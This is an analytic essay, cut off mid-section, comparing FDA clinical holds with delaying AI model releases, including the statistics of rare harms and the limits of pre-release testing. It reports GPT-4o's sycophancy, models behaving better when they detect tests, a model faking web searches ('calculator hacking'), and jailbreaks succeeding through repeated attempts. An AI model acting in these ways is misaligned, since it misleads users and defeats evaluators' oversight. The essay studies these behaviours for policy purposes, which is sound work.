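# Clinical Holds and AI Releases: What Survives When Exposure Is Mass, Unconsented and Hard to Recall

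## What a clinical hold controls and where an AI release would fit

A clinical hold is an order by which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prevents a drug study from starting or stops one already under way. The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States and supervises the experiments on people that come before a sale. The hold is an attractive precedent for anyone who wants government to be able to delay the release of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model, because it already lets an agency make a private company wait before exposing people to something new. But the hold governs much less than the phrase "an FDA for AI" might suggest, which limits how far the precedent applies.

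### From filing to first dose

A company normally needs FDA approval before it can market a new drug. Without an exemption, that rule would prevent the trials needed to learn what a drug does in people. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online text of the rules as of June 2026, sets out the exemption. The sponsor, meaning the company or person responsible for the study, files an investigational new drug application (IND). Once the IND is in effect, the sponsor can legally ship the unapproved drug for use in the study.

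The filing contains a protocol for each planned study, which estimates how many people will take part and describes how the investigators will set doses and what they will monitor. It also contains the laboratory and animal results from which the sponsor concluded that the study would be reasonably safe. The filing includes an investigator's brochure, which gives the doctors who run the trial a summary of the drug's known effects and possible risks, and a commitment that an institutional review board (an ethics committee) will review the study. Research done only in test tubes or laboratory animals does not require an IND.

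The sponsor must then wait while FDA reviews the file. The IND goes into effect automatically thirty days after FDA receives it, unless FDA has told the sponsor that the study is on hold. FDA can also clear the study sooner, but the sponsor does not need a letter of approval to start. The wait applies once per IND, so a sponsor that wants to add another study later may begin as soon as it has submitted the new protocol to FDA and the review board has approved it.

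Certain emergency research on people who have not given informed consent is an exception. The sponsor must file a separate IND and may not start until FDA has authorized the study in writing. This exception is narrow, but it matters for the later argument about AI.

### Grounds for a hold, and what happens next

Trials of a new drug generally run in three phases, and the grounds for a hold differ slightly between them. In Phase 1, when people take the drug for the first time, FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives these grounds:

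- subjects (the people in the study) face, or would face, an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators lack the training and experience to run the study;
- the investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the IND contains too little information to assess the risks to subjects;
- the drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the study shuts out men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to fertility or offspring (with some exceptions).

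All of these also apply in Phases 2 and 3, where FDA may also hold a study whose plan is clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives. FDA has this additional ground because it protects the safety and rights of subjects in every phase, but in the later phases it also wants evidence good enough to support a decision about the drug.

FDA can impose a hold without showing that a drug is dangerous if the application has too little information to judge the risks. For an ordinary Phase 1, 2 or 3 trial, the listed grounds cover risks to subjects but not harm to people outside the study, presumably because most drugs have little effect on people who don't take them.

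FDA gives concrete examples of reasons for a hold. The drug may contain impurities that signal a health hazard, or the animal data may not support the planned dose. In another example, the drug could well cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, and the protocol would dose all the subjects at once instead of staggering them. The problem in that case is the schedule of exposure, not whether the drug is acceptable.

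The immediate effect of a clinical hold depends on whether the study has begun. If it has not, investigators may not give the drug to anyone. If it is running, they may not recruit new subjects and put them on the drug, and they are expected to take existing subjects off it unless FDA specifically permits treatment to continue in the interest of patient safety. This exception may exist because stopping a drug abruptly can itself do harm. A hold can be complete or partial, in the terms of older FDA guidance, and it can cover one study under an IND without affecting others.

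Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before it issues an order. It can give the order by telephone, with a written explanation to follow within thirty days. Once the sponsor submits a complete answer to the cited deficiencies, FDA has thirty days to decide whether to lift the hold. Even if FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor may not restart until FDA says the hold is lifted. The sponsor can ask for reconsideration.

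Termination of the IND is a harsher measure than a clinical hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the sponsor must then end every study under the IND and recall or otherwise dispose of all unused supplies of the drug. This is feasible when the supplies are physical stock at known sites.

### The size of a trial, and the gate that comes after it

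Clinical trials expose small numbers of people. According to eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, closely monitored, to study how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 usually involves no more than several hundred people and tests whether the drug works in patients who have the disease. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people, enough to weigh overall benefit against risk. These figures describe normal practice and are not legal limits. Trials are also slow. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which compares drug and AI oversight, gives several months for Phase 1, up to two years for Phase 2 and one to four years for Phase 3.

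To sell the drug, the sponsor also needs marketing approval, which is a separate and later decision. The sponsor submits a very large dossier of trial results, manufacturing data and other tests, and FDA uses it to decide whether the public may buy the drug. The sponsor cannot sell the drug until FDA approves it, however long that takes. After approval, FDA can still ask for changes to the label, require further studies or take the product off the market.

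While a drug is under investigation, its sponsor may not distribute it commercially or even test-market it. To charge for the drug in a trial, the sponsor needs FDA's prior written authorization, and may then recover only the direct costs of supplying it. A clinical hold therefore restricts trials of a drug that is already barred from ordinary commercial sale. The drug stays out of pharmacies until FDA approves it, even if its trials are never put on hold. A hold can delay that approval by delaying the evidence for it.

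### Three ways to release a model

An AI model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Control over a released model therefore depends mostly on who holds the weights and who decides who may use them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access as options for developers, and adds that different levels of risk may call for different strategies. Three forms of release are enough for the comparison with drugs.

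Under limited access, the developer runs the model on machines that it or a partner controls and chooses who can use it. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Mythos, a model that turned out to be good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The company gave access to only a handful of large technology and financial firms, according to *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. The developer keeps the weights and can cut off any user.

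In a hosted general release, the model still runs on those machines, but the public can reach it over the internet, and the developer no longer picks users one by one. The developer keeps the weights, so it can change the model, restrict it or switch it off, though a shutdown can't undo what users have already done with it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described how Anthropic's Claude Fable went offline for weeks in 2026 and came back with new guardrails.

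In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer then controls only its own copy. It can ask a hosting site to take the file down, but that doesn't remove copies people have already saved.

A developer can at least withdraw a hosted model itself after release, but nobody can recall published weights. "General release" covers both forms, so the common claim that nobody can recall a released model is too broad.

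### How drugs came into the argument about AI

The comparison predates the current generation of models. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed barring companies from distributing or selling certain classes of new algorithms without approval from an agency modeled on FDA. Two years later, Mark Nitzberg and Olaf Groth used the phrase in a WIRED article calling for digital clinical trials, which is summarized in CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019). In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended "an FDA-like regulatory regime" to Congress. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) quote that testimony in *An FDA for AI?* and complain, with some justification, that most of the debate until then had proceeded "by means of vague metaphors".

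In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order on future AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. These models would go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". It was unclear at the time whether testing would be compulsory. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the suggestion, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order that President Trump signed in June set up voluntary vetting for up to a month before public release (Newsday, 2026).

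The stronger version still had support in October 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, 2026) gives more of his reasoning. Hinton pointed out that nobody can simply make a new drug and put it on the market. The maker has to convince FDA first, which costs something like a billion dollars, and Hinton thought AI should face at least that requirement.

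Tutt, Marcus, Hassett and Hinton have marketing approval in mind, since they talk about sale, large-scale deployment and release after proof of safety. The clinical hold system, by contrast, requires no proof that a drug is safe and lets a study go ahead if FDA raises no objection. It is a better precedent for a more modest measure, a fixed period in which government may examine an AI model and delay its release. The month of vetting in the 2026 order is about as long as FDA's thirty-day wait, though a sponsor cannot opt out of FDA's.

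### The objection, premise by premise

Suppose someone does propose the hold as the precedent. The obvious complaint is that trials and AI releases are too different for it to work. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. The case for the clinical hold rests on exposure that is small, consented to, monitored and stoppable.
2. A general release of an AI model has none of these features for certain.
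3. A power that makes sense under certain conditions is a good precedent only where those conditions, or close substitutes, also obtain.
4. So the clinical hold is a poor precedent for delaying a general release.

The opening premise describes trials accurately. The phases limit the number of subjects, and the rules require informed consent, with narrow exceptions. A protocol must describe how investigators will monitor the drug's effects, and FDA can order that subjects be taken off the drug. The claim about AI is also fair if it keeps the words "for certain". The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use and shut it down, but both depend on the developer's choices, and neither is possible once the weights are published.

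"Rests on" is ambiguous. Smallness, consent, monitoring and the ability to stop could be the reasons why government may interfere at all, or the reasons why it can interfere so lightly, letting a trial begin after thirty days without a positive decision. The objection needs the first reading, but the drug rules fit the second much better, because FDA's control becomes stricter when a safeguard is missing. Without consent, as in emergency research, the sponsor can't start by default and has to wait for written authorization. When exposure grows from several thousand people to everyone with a prescription, the company again can't proceed by default and has to win marketing approval.

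If that is right, the differences between a trial and a mass release are a reason not to let releases go ahead by default, as trials do unless the regulator imposes a hold. They do not show that government should have less power over releases.

Stoppability is a partial exception, because the objection does have force against one of the two things a hold does, which is to suspend a running study. Suspension is useful only because the study can stop. For an open-weight release, suspension would come too late to do much, and only the power to delay a proposed release would remain.

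Whether AI needs a stricter gate than drug trials have depends on how likely and how bad the harms are, and AI regulators know less about this than FDA does about drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug reviewers mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, which has established measurements and decades of statistics. For frontier models, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign useful probabilities to the harms, or even list them all. Some people take this as a reason for caution about releases, and others as a reason for caution about regulators.

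### Which drug stage does a release resemble?

The objection assumes that a trial should be compared with a general release, but AI development has other stages that it could be compared with. The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* suggests asking where in the AI supply chain each FDA-style intervention might fit, and the same question applies to the clinical hold. A natural first attempt pairs internal testing with early trials, limited access with late trials, and general release with market launch.

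| AI stage | Nearest drug stage | Where the match is weak | FDA's main control at the drug stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Laboratory and animal work; Phase 1 once staff use the model | Many tests expose nobody, yet the model can be stolen | None under the IND rules for laboratory work; clinical hold in Phase 1 |
| Limited access | Phases 2 and 3 | Often no protocol, no comparison group and no end date | Clinical hold |
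| General release | Market launch | The model can change after launch, and published weights cannot be withdrawn | Marketing approval, then monitoring and removal |

Internal testing of an AI model resembles two stages of drug development. Running a model through a set of test problems exposes no member of the public, so it most resembles the laboratory work for which FDA requires no IND. Employees who use the model in their daily work are more like Phase 1 subjects. A developer can also choose to stop at this stage, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026 when it shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether the model would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. The comparison with drugs breaks down because a model poses some risk before any release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug is unlikely to tempt anyone to seize and use it, whereas outsiders might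 steal a model's weights or build a similar model of their own.

Limited access comes closest to a trial because the developer knows who is using the model, can watch them and can cut them off. But a Phase 3 trial is meant to answer a question, and FDA may hold one whose design could not meet its objectives, whereas a bank that gets early access to a model to find holes in its own network is mainly a customer. The rules for expansion also differ. A sponsor that wants significantly more subjects in a study must submit the change to FDA and get the review board's approval before making it, but a developer in a voluntary scheme has no such duty when it gives another hundred firms access.

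General release resembles a drug launch in nearly every respect that matters to a regulator. Nobody enrolls, there is no protocol, and no investigator is responsible for particular users. A developer that sells access is doing what the IND rules expressly forbid a sponsor to do with an investigational drug. Proposals that borrow from FDA tend to put their main gate at this point. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a pre-market approval gate for foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) because it considers this the most obvious point at which risks begin to spread beyond control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which regulators could decide whether to authorize deployment after independent tests. If the results fell short, regulators could ask for more testing, safeguards or training.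 This somewhat resembles a clinical hold, because the developer fixes the fault and comes back, but the gate comes at the same stage as marketing approval.

Comparing an AI model's general release to a drug's launch also has a flaw. A drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer may retrain its model a month after release, and other firms may fine-tune it or build it into software that lets it do more. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a basic difficulty for approval regulation, because the agency has to say when a changed model counts as a new one. The difficulty is in counting launches, though, and it doesn't make any of them resemble a Phase 1 trial.

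Taken literally, a clinical hold would apply to limited access to a model and perhaps to employees' use of it, but not to its public release. It might still delay that release indirectly, as holding a trial delays a drug's approval. This works for drugs because developers cannot skip the trials and still get FDA approval. Carpenter and Ezell make the general point that compulsory testing and the regulator's veto over sale reinforce each other. Without such a veto, a developer facing a hold on its limited-access program could drop the program and release the model to everyone.

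## How the number of people exposed changes what is learned and what is risked

A large Phase 3 trial involves a few thousand people. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Exposing more people makes rare harms easier to notice, but more people also suffer them before anyone notices. Both effects follow from simple arithmetic that applies equally to drugs and models.

### What a clean trial can rule out

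Suppose that a product harms each user with probability p, independently of what happens to the others. Among n users, the chance that at least one comes to harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them escape. If N people use the product after its release, the expected number harmed is

N × p

A trial can reveal a harm only if the harm happens at least once while investigators are watching. Often it doesn't, but the risk may still be above zero. If each person has a probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound, the largest risk that remains plausible. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

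*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article for drug-safety specialists, traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and notes that regulators rely on it. If a side effect is discovered only after a drug goes on sale, the guidance for companies is to base its listed frequency on this rule and not on the number of reports they receive. This can overstate the risk, because 3/n is an upper bound rather than an estimate. The rule also applies to subgroups. If 300 of 3,000 subjects are over 75, the bound for people over 75 is 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound for the whole trial.

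Here is how the numbers work out for a harm that strikes 1 person in 100,000, followed by a release to 100 million people.

| Subjects, none harmed | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 harm | Number harmed after release that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99.9% | 5 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% | 1,000 |

A trial of 3,000 people would miss this harm about 97% of the time, and the release would then harm about 1,000 people. The sponsor would need 300,000 subjects for a 95% chance of seeing even one case before release. Even then, investigators would have little reason to blame the product for a single heart attack or breakdown, because people have them for many reasons.

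If no one is harmed in a trial of n people, the ceiling on the number harmed in a release to N people is 3N/n, so it depends only on the ratio of the release to the trial. When the release is ten times as large as the trial, the ceiling is about 30 people, whether the trial had a thousand subjects or a million. When a release goes straight from 3,000 people to 100 million, the ceiling is 100,000. This favors growth in steps, such as limited access before general release, if the harm shows up quickly and the early users resemble the later ones.

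Sample size is only part of what makes a finding of no harm reassuring. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

### Small percentages of a billion users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

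Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the share for psychosis or mania to ChatGPT's weekly users, then about 800 million, and got about 560,000 people. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people with indicators of suicidal planning. In December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported OpenAI's latest count of more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares have stayed the same, which is a guess, the numbers are now about 840,000 and 1.8 million.

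These numbers measure prevalence, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been just as ill without it, some may have found its replies helpful, and some may have got worse because of it. To separate these groups, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, which a controlled trial is set up to do and a general release is not. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for help with their mental health, but even that goes beyond the estimate, because someone can show signs of mania while asking about a business plan.

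The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, or most of the 560,000. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies to distressed users agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

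The figures do show how many vulnerable people a change to the model can reach. Suppose an update made matters worse for 1 in 100 of the users with signs of psychosis or mania, or 7 in every million users overall. A trial with 3,000 ordinary users would include about two people with such signs, and would have about a 98% chance of including nobody the update harmed. Among 800 million users, the update would harm 5,600.

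N also changes after a developer decides to release. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ChatGPT's weekly users then rose by 200 million in two months that autumn, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version did well in a small user trial, but in general release it proved sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account.

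The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI ran the new version through its offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that involve no users, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Those who got it seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said its behavior felt slightly off, though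 they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could be a safety problem for people in poor mental health. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

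The user trial failed because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery. The formulas above don't support blaming the trial's size. OpenAI described the new version as "noticeably more sycophantic", so the behavior was not rare, and even a modest number of users would have met it many times. A trial a hundred times larger with the same measure would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers.

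The size of the release did make the mistake more serious. An error that would have affected a small test group instead reached a service with hundreds of millions of users in two days. OpenAI's account describes the model's behavior but does not estimate how many people were harmed, so the case is evidence about how a bad update gets past checks and spreads, not about how much harm it causes.

OpenAI responded by treating behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned, in some cases, an early "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and give feedback. OpenAI had said little about this update because it expected the change to be minor, and it promised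 to announce even subtle updates in the future.

A government examiner with FDA's power to hold a study for lack of information might have asked for a sycophancy test. But the examiner would have had to think of it, and the company had not made such a test part of its own process even though it had been discussing the risk for some time.

### Testing a model without exposing anyone

Drug developers eventually have to give a drug to people to learn what it does to them. An AI developer can instead run a model on a million stored user prompts and check the answers before anyone outside the company uses it. If none of the answers fail, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 per million. The 300,000 observations needed to catch a 1-in-100,000 failure would require computing time but no volunteers.

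This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI model needs something like a Phase 3 trial before release. It also makes a short delay more useful than it would be for a drug, since examiners could run millions of prompts in thirty days. It is unclear how much of the risk such tests can find.

Scale is a problem here as well. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure rate of 3 per million would still mean 3,000 failures in every billion answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a smaller example: a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, would produce one harmful answer a day on average. (Their footnote treats this as the chance of at least one such answer on a given day, which is actually about 63%.)

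Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict failures too rare to show up in testing. Their method uses the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. Even if the first answer is harmless, the query has some probability of producing a harmful one, which the researchers call its elicitation probability. The forecast then works like this:

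1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small probabilities so that they can be compared.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
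4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n would exceed is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back gives the likely elicitation probability of the worst query among n.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all. A more general version of the detection formula also uses the forecasts. If each query has its own probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). With enough queries, that chance can approach certainty even if every pᵢ is small.

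Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the method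 correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

That is impressive for a method that needs no failures in the test set, but Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a million test prompts to ten billion real ones requires four. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas the queries in a real release may differ from those used in testing.

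Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail on messages from real users. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that if one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million will probably contain no such prompt, and its ordinary prompts may carry little information about the dangerous one. A deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, an approach with no obvious equivalent for a drug. In two artificial settings, this training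 reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

For more common failures, developers can simulate a release beforehand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the team used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. It checked these forecasts against real traffic, analyzing about 1.3 million conversations in all.

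Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests were right 54% of the time.

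For GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team fixed its predictions before looking at the outcomes, the simulation did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It greatly underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

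The rehearsal exposes no new users, but it relies on records of what people typed to a model already in general release. Outsiders have only public collections of such conversations, and when the team repeated the exercise with one of them, WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A government examiner who wanted the more accurate forecast would need the developer's private logs, or at least its cooperation.

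### What test prompts leave out

Testing a model on prompts shows what it writes but not how its replies affect the people who read them. A simulation can estimate how often a model will agree with a user's delusion, but not whether the user then stops taking medication. The simulation that Williams and colleagues built regenerates a single reply in a conversation that someone has already had, so it can't follow a person whose beliefs change over weeks of use. To learn about this kind of harm, an AI developer has to observe people, much as a drug company does.

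People also use new models in new ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do, because old conversations contain few attempts at tasks the old model couldn't do. A simulation can also miss very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) can estimate rare events with as few as 200 evaluations by working toward progressively worse cases instead of waiting for them to appear. But they tested their method only on models that produce overlong or repetitive answers, and they warn against reading its probabilities as rates in real use, because these refer to artificial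 prompts that the method generates.

Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It labeled as tests 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations. Much of the difference came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the results look too good. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem, since the rate at which models showed signs of suspicion was then within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Replay helps less with dangerous situations that have never occurred, because testers have to invent them.

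The formulas treat users as independent, which is roughly fair for a drug whose side effects depend on each patient's body, but less so for a model, because every copy has the same weights and the same flaw. Suppose one product harms each of its 100 million users with an independent probability of 1%, while another has a 1% chance of harming all 100 million at once, perhaps because some news event triggers a hidden fault. The expected number harmed is a million in both cases. The first product will harm very close to a million people, and a trial of 3,000 would find about 30 cases. The second has a 99% chance of harming nobody, and a trial held before the trigger would find no cases however many people took part. If the model is hosted, though, a single repair reaches everyone, as it did with GPT-4o.

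Attackers look for failures deliberately, whereas the analysis so far treats them as accidents. Even innocent rewording can make a harmful answer much more likely. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of 25 versions. Repeating a request can also work. In their tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests on a single try and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. These are small models, and stronger ones may resist better, but the same arithmetic applies to any model. If an attack succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then publish the prompt.

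When a user is an attacker, the number of users is also a poor guide to the number of victims. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the people who take it, so N × p is a reasonable count of those harmed. But one user who gets help with a cyberattack or a weapon may harm thousands of people who have never used the model. Restricting a model to a few users therefore does not limit the number of victims in the way that a small trial limits the number of injured subjects.

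## Consent by trial subjects, by users and by people who never use the model

The people most at risk in a drug trial have agreed to take part. A family can lose its savings to a fraudster who wrote his messages with a chatbot, without having agreed to anything or perhaps ever having used the chatbot. Consent therefore separates users, who have at least clicked to agree, from everyone else exposed to an AI model. Drug law has detailed rules for people who knowingly take an experimental product, but it covers bystanders much less thoroughly.

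### What a trial subject agrees to

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (1981) bars an investigator from involving anyone in research without informed consent, given personally or through a legal representative, unless an exception applies. The investigator must ask in language the person understands, minimize pressure and allow enough time to decide. The investigator must also explain the study's purpose, length and experimental procedures, the foreseeable risks, the possible benefits, any other treatment that might suit the person better and how confidential the records will be. If the risk is more than minimal, the explanation must include whether compensation or medical care is available after an injury. Where appropriate, the investigator also warns that some risks may be unforeseeable and promises to share new findings that might change the person's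 mind about taking part.

A trial subject normally signs and dates a written consent form. FDA's *Informed Consent Information Sheet* describes the form as one part of a longer process that includes an interview with someone who knows the study and can answer questions. The form may not waive the subject's legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. The subject must also be told that they can leave at any time without penalty or loss of benefits.

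Consent is necessary in an ordinary trial, but it is not sufficient. An institutional review board has to approve the consent form and, as Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, check before recruitment begins that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable in relation to the benefits. In the United States such a board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. Even if a volunteer fully understands a reckless study and still wants to join, the board should reject the study, and FDA can put it on hold.

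### A click compared with a consent form

Chatbot users usually accept the terms of service when they open an account. These terms vary by company and country, but those of large consumer services have much in common.

| Element | Drug trial | Typical chatbot terms |
|---|---|---|
| How people agree | An interview and a signed form | A click, or simply using the service |
| Risks | The investigator describes the foreseeable ones | A general warning that answers may be wrong |
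| Alternatives | The investigator must mention any that might be better | None |
| Liability | The form may not waive claims for negligence | The company limits its liability as far as the law allows |
| New information | The investigator may have to pass on important findings | The company may change the model and need not explain how |
| Leaving | At any time, without penalty | At any time, by closing the account |
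| Outside review | A review board approves the form | None |

Software contracts and trial consent forms differ most in their liability clauses. Software contracts routinely limit negligence claims, but FDA's rules prohibit investigators from putting such a limit in a consent form.

Users and trial subjects are most alike in their freedom to leave. In one respect a user can leave more easily, because a drug may stay in a trial subject's body for weeks after the last dose. But employees whose firm has built its work around the model, or students whose school requires it, are less free to stop using it.

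Terms of service also rely on the user being able to decide whether to accept them. Researchers can enroll an adult who lacks that capacity in a trial only if a legal representative agrees or an exception applies. Chatbot companies have no comparable check, although OpenAI estimates that several hundred thousand of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A developer could improve consent among a few thousand users under limited access by describing the known risks, naming a contact for problems and telling them when the model changes. It could not interview a billion people, and better consent forms would not help people who never see one.

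### How FDA treats missing consent

FDA's rules allow experimental treatment without consent in a few situations, and the conditions become heavier as the stakes rise.

Since a rule change in December 2023, a review board may waive consent for a study that involves no more than minimal risk, if the study would not be feasible otherwise and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A doctor may also give an experimental drug without consent to a patient who is about to die and cannot communicate, if there is no time to reach a representative and no equally good approved treatment. A doctor outside the study has to confirm these facts in writing, beforehand if possible and otherwise within five working days.

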